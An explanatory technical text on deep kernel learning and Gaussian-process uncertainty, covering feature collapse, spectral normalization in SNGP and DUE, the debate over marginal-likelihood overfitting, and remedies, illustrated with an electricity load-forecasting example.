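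This independence from outcomes is exact only for Gaussian noise. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) derive the same outcome-free variance formula for squared error. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, they weight each training case by p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability, so outcomes affect the variance through p. A case with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and one with p = 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01.

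### A ceiling on the width of intervals

With an RBF kernel, the posterior variance never exceeds the signal variance s², so the intervals have a maximum width. In the running example, the widest possible 90% interval is plus or minus 1.73 standard deviations, or 690 MW.

Suppose new data centres add 1,600 MW to an average day, and the features move far from all training cases. The forecast returns to the long-run average of 3,000 MW, plus or minus 690, while the actual load is 4,600 MW. The NLPD of that forecast is 8.2, compared with 2.8 for an error half as large. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm would work well here, since the variance is at its maximum, but the interval would still be far too narrow to cover the actual load.

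For classification, there is a good argument for letting the variance level off far from the data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, treat uncertainty estimation as a game against nature, in which nature may choose any outcome probabilities for unfamiliar inputs. They show that the strategy that minimises the worst expected score is to use the learned prediction for familiar inputs and give all K classes equal probability for unfamiliar ones. The result holds for a family of scores that includes the log score. A GP output layer roughly follows this strategy, because far from the data its mean goes to zero and its variance to its maximum.

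The argument doesn't apply to load forecasting. Equal probabilities are the most cautious forecast when there are finitely many classes, but load is continuous. However wide a Gaussian forecast is, its log score can be arbitrarily bad if the outcome is extreme enough. If engineers know the range of feasible loads, the most cautious forecast is a uniform distribution over that range, which may be much wider than the GP's interval.

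The ceiling on the variance is also set using familiar data. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the kernel's amplitude by minimising the log score on a small held-out set of familiar cases. They found that the amplitude had little effect on OOD detection, which depends only on the ranking of the variances. But it does affect the width of intervals, and familiar cases provide little information about how wide an interval should be far from the training data.

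*Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (Paulin, Jung and Benczúr, 2026) uses a deep kernel whose amplitude and length scales depend on the input, so the ceiling set by the prior variance can differ between regions of the data. Far from all data, though, the network has to extrapolate the amplitude.

### Different inputs with the same features

The analysis so far takes the features as given. Suppose an unfamiliar window should lie at distance 3 from the training case, but the network maps it to distance 0.1. Its posterior variance is then 0.10 instead of about 1.00, and the forecast is 3,724 ± 294 MW instead of 3,008 ± 690 MW. In this failure, called feature collapse, the network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features, so the GP applies its formula correctly but to the wrong distance.

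A single hidden unit can keep the variance low on an unfamiliar input. In a cool region where heating drives demand, a network might learn the feature max(0, 15 − temperature in °C), which is useful in training but equals zero at both 16 °C and 40 °C. If no other feature depends on temperature, the region's first severe heatwave has the same features as a mild day with the same calendar and load history. It therefore gets the same low variance, even though air conditioners are pushing demand to a record.

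*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that joint training rewards collapse. The log marginal likelihood contains the term −½ log det(K + σ²I), which is larger when the training cases are closer together. For two cases with the settings of the running example, the term is −0.10 if they are 3 apart and 0.78 if they coincide. Merging them therefore raises the term by 0.88, and if their outcomes are equal, the data-fit term also improves. The paper also gives an informal proof that the marginal likelihood can grow without limit if the network can place cases arbitrarily close together and the fitted noise variance can approach zero. In practice, the network's limited capacity prevents this.

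The proof covers only training cases. It does not show that unfamiliar inputs end up among them, which the paper illustrates with a two-dimensional example. The training data form two clusters, one for each class. An unconstrained network compressed the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point from a region unrelated to the training data landed on top of one of the classes.

Training on squared error or classification error carries a similar risk without any such reward. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that a network can discard much of its input if the rest is enough to predict well on the training distribution. A related result uses a linear output layer instead of a GP. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that Bayesian linear regression on learned features can drastically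 underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce, including in gaps between data-rich regions.

### Level and scale removed before the network

Some forecasting networks normalise each input window by its own mean and standard deviation:

x̃ = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

They forecast in these normalised units, then convert the result back. The examples so far have instead used long-run standardisation, which subtracts the same average from every window.

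Load readings of 2,600, 3,000 and 3,400 MW have normalised values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a lockdown reduces every reading by 20%, to 2,080, 2,400 and 2,720 MW, the normalised values stay the same. Multiplying any window by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves x̃ unchanged, so the network produces identical features and the posterior variance is identical, whatever the kernel. No constraint on the network can prevent this, because normalisation removes the window's level and scale before the first layer.

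The result is stranger in megawatts, because converting back multiplies the interval's width by the window's own standard deviation, which is 20% smaller in the lockdown window. The lockdown forecast therefore has a narrower interval in megawatts than the ordinary forecast.

Normalising each window lets the forecast follow a new level instead of returning to an outdated average. This works well if tomorrow's load scales with last week's, because a low week with a familiar shape is then a familiar case. Removing the level does harm only when a change of level brings a change in behaviour. A simple remedy is to give the GP the window's mean and standard deviation as additional features. In the example, the mean drops by 600 MW, or 1.5 long-run standard deviations. If this drop is also 1.5 length scales, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.90.

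### Limiting how far distances can change

The main proposal against feature collapse is to require that the network roughly preserve distances. With g as the network that produces the features, the requirement is

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs, with fixed positive numbers L₁ and L₂. The lower bound prevents collapse, because inputs that are far apart must have features that are some distance apart. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps. A function that satisfies both is bi-Lipschitz. The smallest L₂ that works for a function is its Lipschitz constant.

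Liu and colleagues justify this by the game against nature, where the best strategy requires knowing whether an input is familiar. They judge familiarity by distance from the training data. However, their formal definition uses the *average* squared distance, which doesn't quite fit a GP. Suppose the training data contains equal numbers of winter days at 0 and summer days at 10, but no spring days. A spring day at 5 has an average squared distance of 25, while a winter day has 50. By this definition the spring day is more familiar, yet the GP's variance is close to 1 for the spring day and close to its minimum for the winter day. The GP's behaviour is sensible, so the definition is best read as a loose description of it.

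Residual networks offer a way to obtain the lower bound. A residual block adds a learned change r(x) to its input and outputs x + r(x). Suppose r has Lipschitz constant α, with α less than 1. Then r can cancel at most a fraction α of the distance between two inputs:

‖x + r(x) − x′ − r(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖r(x) − r(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖x − x′‖

By the same reasoning, the block stretches distances by at most a factor of 1 + α. A stack of B blocks keeps distances between (1 − α)^B and (1 + α)^B times their original size.

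Spectral normalization controls α by limiting the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the norm exceeds a chosen limit c, the algorithm scales the matrix down until the norm equals c. The usual nonlinear functions don't stretch distances further, so if r consists of one such layer, its Lipschitz constant is at most c.

### SNGP step by step

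SNGP combines this constraint with the random Fourier features φ(z) described earlier. For regression with known noise variance, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw the random frequencies of the waves once, and keep them fixed.
2. For each small batch of cases, adjust the network's weights and the output weights θ by gradient descent, as for an ordinary network.
3. After each adjustment, estimate the spectral norm λ of every hidden weight matrix W. Where λ exceeds c, replace W by (c/λ)W.
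4. During the last pass through the data, build up the matrix P = I/s² + (1/σ²) Σᵢ φ(zᵢ)φ(zᵢ)ᵀ, and invert it at the end.
5. For a new window, compute its features z and waves φ(z). The forecast mean is φ(z)ᵀθ, and the posterior variance is φ(z)ᵀP⁻¹φ(z).

In step 3, the algorithm multiplies a trial vector by W and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. Liu and colleagues found that one round per training step was enough. For classification, step 4 weights each case by p(1 − p), as described above.

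The method is appealing because it takes little compute. A forecast requires one run of one network, plus some arithmetic with a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of training cases. In an image test, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten networks.

### DUE and the choice of approximation

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), proposed by van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses the same kind of constrained residual network but puts a GP with inducing points on top. Before training, it passes 1,000 random training cases through the network, clusters their features, and places the inducing points at the cluster centres. The average distance between these features sets the initial length scale. Training then adjusts the network, the inducing points and the kernel settings together by maximising the variational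 bound, with spectral normalization at every step.

Ten inducing points were enough to classify photographs into ten classes, and using 1,000 did not improve accuracy. One pass through the training data took about 4% longer than for a standard network. The features form one cluster per class, which suits a few well-placed points. Load forecasting has no such classes, so a forecasting model would probably need more points.

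The two approximations differ most in regions far from the data. Inducing points leave the kernel intact, so the variance returns to s² there, whereas a large training set can make the variance from random waves too small. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a curve with a wide gap in the training inputs. With 1,000 training cases, SNGP's interval was wide in the gap, but with a million it looked the same there as it did where there were data. DUE's interval in the gap was similar for both training set sizes.

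Liu and colleagues later used the same curve and found the opposite. The random waves followed the exact GP closely, apart from some ripples, while a GP with inducing points did not return properly to its prior in the gap. They add that newer versions of the inducing-point method may not have this problem. By the formulas, DUE should do better here, because far from every inducing point the kernel values b in the variance formula of the previous section go to zero and leave exactly s². A failure to return to the prior must then come from the placement of the points or from a gap that is short relative to the length scale. The shrinking variance of a fixed set of waves, by contrast, is built into the approximation.

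### How much the distance bound guarantees

Even when all its conditions hold, the lower bound can be too weak to be useful. Ten residual blocks whose learned parts have Lipschitz constant 0.9 keep distances between 0.1¹⁰ (one ten-billionth) and 1.9¹⁰ (about 613) times their original size. A window at distance 3 from the nearest training case could therefore have features at a distance of only 0.0000000003, and the GP's variance would be near its minimum. A trained network may come nowhere near these worst cases, but the bound does not rule them out.

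A tighter limit would help preserve distances. But to guarantee that ten blocks together shrink no distance by more than half, α must be at most 0.067, and each block could then change its input only slightly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an overly strict limit pushes the network towards leaving its input unchanged, and they describe strict preservation as "both impossible and likely undesirable".

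With α = 1 or more, the lower bound disappears. For example, the one-dimensional function r(x) = max(0, −x) has Lipschitz constant 1, and a block with output x + r(x) collapses every negative x to zero. A limit of 1 or above therefore can't rule out collapse. Most of the published models used limits in this range, or applied a lower one where the argument doesn't hold.

| Model | Network and task | Limit c | Lower bound from the residual argument |
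|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Wide ResNet, photographs | 6 | None |
| SNGP | BERT, requests to a chatbot | 0.95, on one non-residual layer | None |
| DUE | Wide ResNet, photographs | 3 | None |
| DUE | Small residual networks, toy data and medical regression | 0.95 | A factor of 0.05 per residual layer |

Liu and colleagues raised the limit for Wide ResNet, a residual network for images, because lower values hurt accuracy. They left the main layers of BERT, a language model, unconstrained because they judged that its pre-training already preserved distances well. The one BERT layer they did constrain has no skip connection, so the limit bounds how much it can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them. In DUE's medical model, three residual layers could still shrink a distance by a factor of 8,000, and the argument does not cover the layer that first turns the inputs into features.

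Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, is a further complication. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 in the batch-normalization layers of ordinary trained networks, and 95% of the values were above 1. SNGP does not constrain these layers. DUE does, but its limit of 3 guarantees only the upper bound.

The number of features is a more basic obstacle. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can be bi-Lipschitz. This rules out a load forecaster that turns 2,016 inputs into 64 features. Near any window, there are at least 1,952 independent directions in which a small step leaves the features unchanged to first order. Smith and colleagues use this to find collapsed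 pairs by repeatedly taking a tiny step in one of these directions and recomputing the directions. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the total change in the input stays large while the change in the features shrinks towards zero.

This theorem rules out a guarantee that distances are preserved between every possible pair of inputs, but it does not prove that realistic windows collapse. Real load histories follow daily and weekly patterns and occupy a small part of the 2,016-dimensional space, and a network could preserve distances within that part. However, an unfamiliar window may well differ from past windows in a direction in which they did not vary.

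Smith and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position. These networks often reduce resolution by dropping positions, such as every second one, which removes rapid variations but can preserve slow ones. They prove that a residual block keeps a lower bound on the slowly varying part of the distance between two images if slow variation dominates the difference and the block's learned part has a Lipschitz constant below 1. An hourly load forecaster that keeps every fourth position can represent cycles of eight hours or longer. Applied in one dimension, the same reasoning suggests that this forecaster could preserve an unusual daily profile but lose a rapid oscillation.

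The conditions are again demanding. For a whole network, the difference between the two inputs must be mainly slow variation at every stage before a reduction in resolution. Smith and colleagues have not proved that this happens, and they doubt it can be proved without further assumptions. But they report experiments in which the broader conclusions seemed to hold under relaxed conditions.

SNGP's output stage can also discard distance. Liu and colleagues randomly projected image features onto 128 dimensions, and in all their experiments they applied layer normalization before the GP. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a feature vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so two vectors that differ only in overall level and scale become identical, as with window normalization.

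The methods can still work in practice, but their successes need another explanation. Liu and colleagues tested the two components of SNGP separately, which gives some idea of how much each contributes. The table shows the ROC-AUC for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Plain network | GP layer only | GP layer and spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes; house numbers | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
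| Photographs in 100 classes; house numbers | 0.799 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| DNA of known bacteria; of new bacteria | 0.640 | 0.654 | 0.672 |
| Chatbot requests within its scope; outside it | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.969 |

The first three rows come from the 2022 paper and the last from the 2020 paper. On photographs, the GP layer accounts for most or all of the gain, and the effect of spectral normalization is within the reported spread between runs. Its clearest benefit is on chatbot requests, but the residual argument doesn't explain that benefit because the constraint applied to only one layer and gave no lower bound.

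Van Amersfoort and colleagues report a larger contrast for two earlier deep-kernel models, which had ROC-AUCs of 0.498 and 0.876 with an unconstrained network and both reached about 0.96 with a constrained one. But the unconstrained network was VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the constrained one was a Wide ResNet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of spectral normalization from that of the architecture. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also say that DUE's uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct, because the steps that reduce resolution are not bi-Lipschitz.

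Papers that apply the methods do not always include these qualifications. *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models* (Xue, Chung and colleagues, April 2026) still states that SNGP's distance-preserving property "ensures" that relative distances between inputs carry over to the latent space.

### Whether raw distance is the right distance

Preserving the distance between raw inputs isn't obviously desirable in a forecasting network. In Debnath and Mia's format, a week of data contains 1,008 readings of load, weather and renewable share, and 1,008 calendar values. Two ordinary weeks that differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each reading are 6.35 apart. Two weeks that differ only in a public holiday, which changes 24 hourly flags from 0 to 1, are 4.90 apart. A model that preserved these distances would treat the small fluctuations as more novel than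 the holiday, although the holiday affects demand far more.

Features are learned to replace raw distance with a better measure, and a strict distance bound partly reverses that. Postels and colleagues make the general point that spectral normalization ties the features to a fixed measure, Euclidean distance, which is hard to justify for high-dimensional data. Depending on the measure, the features may lose useful information or become too sensitive to trivial changes.

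Liu and colleagues reply that a bound on raw distance still provides some protection for meaningful distance. Let ρ be the ratio of meaningful to raw distance for a pair of inputs. If the distance between their features is at least L₁ times the raw distance, it is also at least L₁/ρ times the meaningful distance. So as long as ρ is finite, two inputs that differ meaningfully can't have identical features. But the protection is weakest where ρ is large because a small change in the input matters a lot, as with the word "not" in a sentence or the holiday flag. Liu and colleagues concede that the guarantee is loose because it treats all directions alike.

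The better argument for preserving distance is that the training data show only which differences mattered in the past, and an unfamiliar input may differ in a way whose effect they could not show. In the heatwave example, the training data gave no reason to distinguish 16 °C from 40 °C. If the network had retained some sensitivity to temperature anyway, the GP's variance could have risen. The drawback is some false alarms over differences that turn out to be harmless.

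A network can keep information about its inputs without having to preserve the raw distances between them. Postels and colleagues describe methods that add a second task, such as reconstructing the input from the features, so that the network can't discard everything irrelevant to the forecast. A network built entirely from reversible layers loses nothing before its output stage, but van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that such networks need much more memory and can be difficult to train. Experts who know which changes matter can also train the network on altered examples. For load data, they could add small measurement errors, which should barely change the features, and swap holiday flags, which should change them a lot.

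## Mathematical and experimental tests of joint training

Joint training adjusts every weight of the network to raise the GP's marginal likelihood. In early work on deep kernels, Wilson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the marginal likelihood calibrates the model's complexity automatically, "without the need for regularization or cross-validation". If so, a forecaster could train thousands of weights this way without setting data aside for checking, and still trust the predicted variance.

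The claim rests on two terms of the log marginal likelihood, the data-fit term −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and the complexity term −½ log det(K + σ²I). A flexible prior spreads its probability over many possible sets of outcomes, so its determinant is large and each set has a low probability. A rigid prior concentrates its probability on a few sets, but it fits badly if the actual outcomes are not among them. Maximising the sum of the two terms should therefore select the most rigid kernel that still fits the data.

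This usually works when there are only a length scale and two variances to choose. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) explains why it may not work for a larger search. A wide enough search can find a prior concentrated on the training outcomes themselves. Such a prior counts as simple because it can produce little else, even though it has only memorised the data.

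Lotfi's team demonstrated this with a GP whose mean function was a small neural network. After training by marginal likelihood, the network followed the training points too closely, and the model was confident and wrong outside their range. The complexity term contains K but not the mean function, so it did not restrain the network. The same would apply to a forecaster that uses a neural forecast as the mean and a GP for the residual, with both parts trained by marginal likelihood. In a deep kernel, the network is inside K and affects the complexity term, but the direction in which that term pushes the network is disputed.

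### The argument that training correlates every point

Ober and colleagues begin with a result about the data-fit term. Write the kernel as k = s²k̂, where s² is the signal variance and k̂ gives correlations, and write the noise variance as σ² = s²σ̂². Then K + σ²I equals s²(K̂ + σ̂²I). Setting the derivative of the log marginal likelihood with respect to s² to zero gives

s² = (1/n) yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂²I)⁻¹y

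Inserting this value makes the data-fit term exactly −n/2, whatever the network does. This is their Proposition 1. At the optimum, any difference in marginal likelihood between two kernels must therefore come from the complexity term, which is minus

(n/2) log s² + ½ log det(K̂ + σ̂²I)

Training lowers this quantity. Ober and colleagues argue that training can't lower s² much without harming the fit, so it mainly shrinks the determinant. The determinant shrinks as the cases become more strongly correlated. A network with many weights can therefore raise the marginal likelihood by correlating all the cases, including unrelated ones.

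They illustrated the problem with 200 points on a one-dimensional curve. The deep kernel had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features, and they trained it on all the data at once for 10,000 steps. Its fit was jagged and extrapolated wildly beyond the data, while a GP with an ordinary RBF kernel gave a smooth fit. An ordinary network with the same hidden layers and training schedule also overfitted, but less than the deep kernel.

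The training curves match the proposition. In five runs from different starting weights, the data-fit term settled near −100, which is −n/2 for 200 points, and the complexity term accounted for most of the remaining differences between runs. The kernel in the main example gave correlations close to 1 across the whole input range, and fits with weaker correlations had lower marginal likelihoods. Training was also unstable, and different runs ended in very different fits.

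### The reply, and a test with two points

The original authors answered four years later. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, accept the algebra of Proposition 1 but reject the conclusion. The optimal s² is not a fixed number, since it depends on the outcomes and on every kernel setting. Substituting it into the complexity term gives

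(n/2) log[(1/n) yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂²I)⁻¹y] + ½ log det(K̂ + σ̂²I)

The first part is a data-fit term in a different place. According to the reply, the original argument would apply to an ordinary RBF kernel too. A very long length scale also correlates all points and shrinks the determinant, so if nothing counteracted this, standard GP fits would look almost like straight lines.

Two cases without noise are enough to test both positions. Let r be the correlation the kernel gives them, and let their outcomes be either (1, 1) or (1, −1). The optimal signal variance is 1/(1 + r) for equal outcomes and 1/(1 − r) for opposite ones. After inserting it, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

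½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)) for outcomes (1, 1)

−½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)) for outcomes (1, −1)

| Correlation r | Signal variance, (1, 1) | Objective, (1, 1) | Signal variance, (1, −1) | Objective, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 2 | −0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 10 | −1.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.65 | 100 | −2.65 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 3.80 | 1,000 | −3.80 |

The data-fit term is −1 throughout the table, as Proposition 1 requires for two cases. But the objective rises with r when the outcomes agree and falls when they differ. The reply is therefore right that the outcomes still matter, and the claim that training improves the objective by correlating points regardless of their outcomes is too strong.

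But for equal outcomes the gain has no upper limit, and the reply's comparison with the RBF kernel fails. Lengthening the length scale raises the correlation of every pair, including pairs with different outcomes, and the penalty for those pairs limits how far it can go. A network can move two cases with equal outcomes together and leave the rest apart. If a hot Sunday and a mild Tuesday happened to have the same load, the objective would reward this kind of feature collapse, because merging the two days would raise the marginal likelihood even if the match was a coincidence.

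Exact ties are rare in load data, but near ties are common. For outcomes y₁ and y₂ with the same sign, the best correlation in the noise-free example is 2y₁y₂/(y₁² + y₂²). Loads of 400 and 320 MW above average, or 1 and 0.8 standard deviations, give a best correlation of 0.976, which an RBF kernel produces when the two cases are only 0.22 length scales apart. Noise limits the gain from merging two equal outcomes to at most 1.52 if the noise variance is fixed at a tenth of the signal variance. But training normally adjusts the noise variance too, and can lower it as the fit improves.

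The example does not explain why correlations were close to 1 everywhere in the toy problem, where the outcomes differ. Highly correlated function values can still differ if the signal variance is large. At r = 0.99 and s² = 100, the difference between two function values has a standard deviation of 1.4. The table shows that this solution has a drawback, so unstable training may have contributed to the high correlations.

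Mild over-correlation can also occur with a simple kernel. Lotfi and colleagues, including Andrew Gordon Wilson, the first author of the reply, fitted RBF kernels to 100 datasets drawn from a GP with a length scale of 4. With fewer than about 20 points, maximising the marginal likelihood consistently gave too long a length scale. The bias disappeared with more data, because one length scale cannot adapt to thousands of cases. More data may not give the same protection with a network, whose weights can adapt to that many cases.

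### Five regression datasets

The reply contains no new experiments, so the evidence on how often this matters comes mainly from Ober and colleagues. They used five standard regression datasets, each split randomly 20 times into 90% training and 10% test cases. The deep kernels and the plain networks had the same hidden layers. They trained one version of each on all the data at every step and another on small batches of 32 or 100 cases. Their baseline was an ordinary GP.

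The table gives the average log likelihood per test case. This is the NLPD with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary GP | Network, all data | Network, batches | Deep kernel, all data | Deep kernel, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.33 | −132.41 | −5.61 | −67.55 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.62 | −2.63 | 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
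| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.14 | −1.86 | −1.29 |

On the Boston dataset, the deep kernel trained on all the data fitted the training cases almost perfectly, but its typical test error was 0.41 standard deviations of the outcome. If its predicted standard deviation were the same for every case, its test log likelihood of −67.55 would imply a value of about 0.035, which would make its intervals about twelve times too narrow. The ordinary GP's typical error was only slightly smaller, at 0.37, so the deep kernel failed mostly in its uncertainty estimates.

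When trained on all the data, the deep kernel had a worse test score than the plain network on three of the five datasets and a better score on the other two, Boston and Kin40K. This supports the claim that joint training can be worse than using no GP, though it is not always worse.

Choosing between the deep kernels by marginal likelihood, their training objective, would have picked the one with worse test scores on four of the five datasets. On Boston, the objective reached 2.47 per case for the model trained on all the data at once and 0.47 for the model trained in batches, but the batch-trained model was far better on test cases. Energy, Power and Protein showed the same reversal, although the two objectives were almost equal on Protein. On Kin40K, the batch-trained model was better on both measures.

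The test and training cases came from the same random split, so no change in conditions contributed to these failures. The 2015 comparisons could not have revealed the failures because they measured errors, not stated uncertainty.

### Estimating age from photographs

In their most detailed experiment, Ober and colleagues used a larger network to predict a person's age from a photograph, with 20,000 of 23,708 images for training. They first trained an ordinary network with ten features, then fitted a GP with 1,000 inducing points to the frozen features, and finally trained the network and GP together. They did this with batches of 100 and again with batches of 200.

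The table shows averages over three runs, with standard errors. The training bound is the per-case variational lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The test error is in standard deviations of age.

| Model | Batch size | Training bound | Test error | Test log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100 | – | 0.40 | −48.73 ± 1.64 |
| GP on frozen features | 100 | 1.05 ± 0.30 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | −7.55 ± 3.42 |
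| GP with fine-tuned features | 100 | 1.03 ± 0.10 | 0.38 ± 0.02 | −4.74 ± 1.35 |
| GP on frozen features | 200 | 0.75 ± 0.34 | 0.23 ± 0.07 | −5.36 ± 4.78 |
| GP with fine-tuned features | 200 | 1.43 ± 0.04 | 0.34 ± 0.02 | −10.43 ± 2.94 |

Every version with a GP scored far better than the network alone. But when the batch size doubled, the fine-tuned model's training bound rose from 1.03 to 1.43 while its test log likelihood fell from −4.74 to −10.43. Its errors became slightly smaller, so its stated uncertainty must have shrunk too much. If the errors were Gaussian and the stated uncertainty was the same for every face, nominal 90% intervals would have contained about 36% of the true ages with the smaller batch and 26% with the larger.

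Three runs are few for results that vary this much. The drop in test log likelihood is 1.8 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence for choosing between frozen and fine-tuned features is weaker. Fine-tuning looks better with batches of 100 and freezing with batches of 200, but both differences are smaller than their standard errors.

The same experiment with randomly cropped and mirrored photographs gave clearer results. The fine-tuned model's test log likelihood fell from −0.76 ± 0.03 to −1.55 ± 0.17 as the batch size doubled. With the larger batch, the frozen version was probably better, at −0.63 ± 0.30. But the plain network also deteriorated, from −1.22 to −2.72, so the GP's objective cannot be the only cause. The experimenters also kept the number of training steps the same, so the larger batches gave the model twice as many passes through the data,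 which could cause overfitting on its own.

On a dataset of photographs in ten classes, raising the batch size from 100 to 500 lowered the fine-tuned model's test log likelihood from −1.13 to −1.45, with standard errors of 0.01 or less. The frozen version improved from −1.14 to −1.07. This is the clearest evidence that changing only the training procedure can make harmless fine-tuning harmful, although the plain network also got worse.

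### Small batches and frozen features

Small batches are the easiest remedy, and *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* had already introduced them to make training scale. In the regression tests, they improved the deep kernel's test score on all five datasets. But they leave the objective unchanged, because the average gradient over batches is the gradient of the same bound, so merging cases with equal outcomes still raises that bound. Presumably the noise in the gradients keeps training from reaching the solutions that exploit this. If so, longer training or larger batches could bring the problem back. The batch size also has to be tuned on held-out data, although the marginal likelihood was supposed to make such tuning unnecessary.

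Wilson and colleagues reply that deep kernels do not often need small batches to succeed in practice, and that they regularly perform well when trained on all the data, even with small datasets. Training on all the data does work well on Kin40K, but not on Boston or Energy. Wilson and colleagues agree with the other group that marginal likelihood can overfit, and they recommend choosing the training procedure to suit the application, with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) as one option.

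Freezing the features prevents most overfitting of the marginal likelihood, since training then fits only the kernel settings and the approximate posterior. Ober and colleagues also tested frozen features on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, training on all of them at once. Joint training overfitted, while the frozen version had a worse training loss and slightly better test accuracy than the other models.

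Freezing the network does not help if it has already overfitted. In the age task, the network's typical error was 0.04 on training faces and 0.40 on new ones. The features of the training faces predict age almost perfectly, so a GP fitted to them can end up with a noise variance that is far too small for new faces. Fitting the GP's variances to cases that were not used to train the network would address this.

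The number of features also mattered. With five features instead of ten, the frozen model had an error of 0.17 on both training and test faces, and its test log likelihood was much higher than the fine-tuned model's (0.37 ± 0.03 versus −2.61 ± 0.26). The wide error ranges in the ten-feature results would make sense if some runs fit similarly well and others overfitted. A forecaster who freezes features should therefore train the model several times before trusting the variance.

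Some applications avoid training most of the representation on their own outcomes. *DTI-GP (2025)*, a model of how drugs bind to proteins, combines precomputed molecular fingerprints and protein descriptions with small-batch training, and gives over-correlation as the reason. *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories (2026)*, which applies a deep kernel to patients' records over time, also names small batches and extra regularisation as protection. These choices show that practitioners take the risk seriously, but they are not evidence that the remedies work.

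### Scoring only the later predictions

The conditional marginal likelihood changes the objective. The ordinary log marginal likelihood is a sum of prediction scores, in which the model predicts each training outcome from those before it:

log p(y) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The first few terms measure how well the prior predicts with almost no data, which matters little for a model that will have thousands of training cases. Lotfi and colleagues drop the early terms and maximise the rest. For deep kernels, they conditioned on 90% of the training data and scored the remaining 10%.

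This gave lower errors on standard regression datasets when there were few training cases, and the advantage shrank as the number grew. With 300 cases, the test likelihood also improved. In a transfer task, where models trained on one set of handwritten characters classified another, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.3% with one kernel and from 75.1% to 76.0% with a second, but fell from 76.0% to 75.6% with a third. Most of these differences are within the reported error margins. The method also reduced errors in estimating head positions for people outside the training set.

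The conditional objective does not solve this problem, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge. They designed it to address underfitting, which occurs when a good kernel has a low marginal likelihood because the kernel's prior also allows many implausible functions. In the two-point example, the conditional objective scores the second outcome given the first. If the outcomes are equal, then as r approaches 1 the prediction approaches the true value and its variance approaches zero, so the objective again increases without limit.

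### Averaging over network weights

Joint training selects one set of weights and treats it as certain. The alternative is to average the forecasts from many plausible sets of weights, so that the variance also includes disagreement between different learned features.

Ober and colleagues first did this for the 200-point curve with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses the whole dataset at every step. The jagged fit disappeared, and the intervals outside the data were even wider than those of the ordinary GP. The approach also worked on a smaller subset of the points, where joint training had overfitted more severely.

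The photograph experiments used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step so that the weights keep moving among plausible values. On the age task without cropped or mirrored photographs, the best ten-feature deep kernel reached a test log likelihood of −4.74 without sampling and 0.42 ± 0.03 with it. The typical error fell from 0.38 to 0.16. But sampling also improved the plain network's log likelihood, from −48.73 to 0.39 ± 0.04. On this task, averaging over weights provided nearly all of the benefit, and the GP added no clear improvement.

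The results differed on the ten-class photographs, where sampling raised the deep kernel's test log likelihood only slightly, from −1.13 to −1.11, and the sampled plain network reached only −1.89. The GP also lowered the expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.13. So the two sources of uncertainty can complement each other, but their relative value depends on the task.

Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that needs less computation. It switches off a random part of the network at each forecast and averages over many forecasts. Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2018) used it in *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* after finding that existing combinations of convolutional networks and GPs were badly calibrated. On photographs in 100 classes, two of three models were overconfident and one was underconfident. Their own model, which combined dropout with a random-feature approximation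 of the GP, had a calibration error of 0.05 and 65% accuracy.

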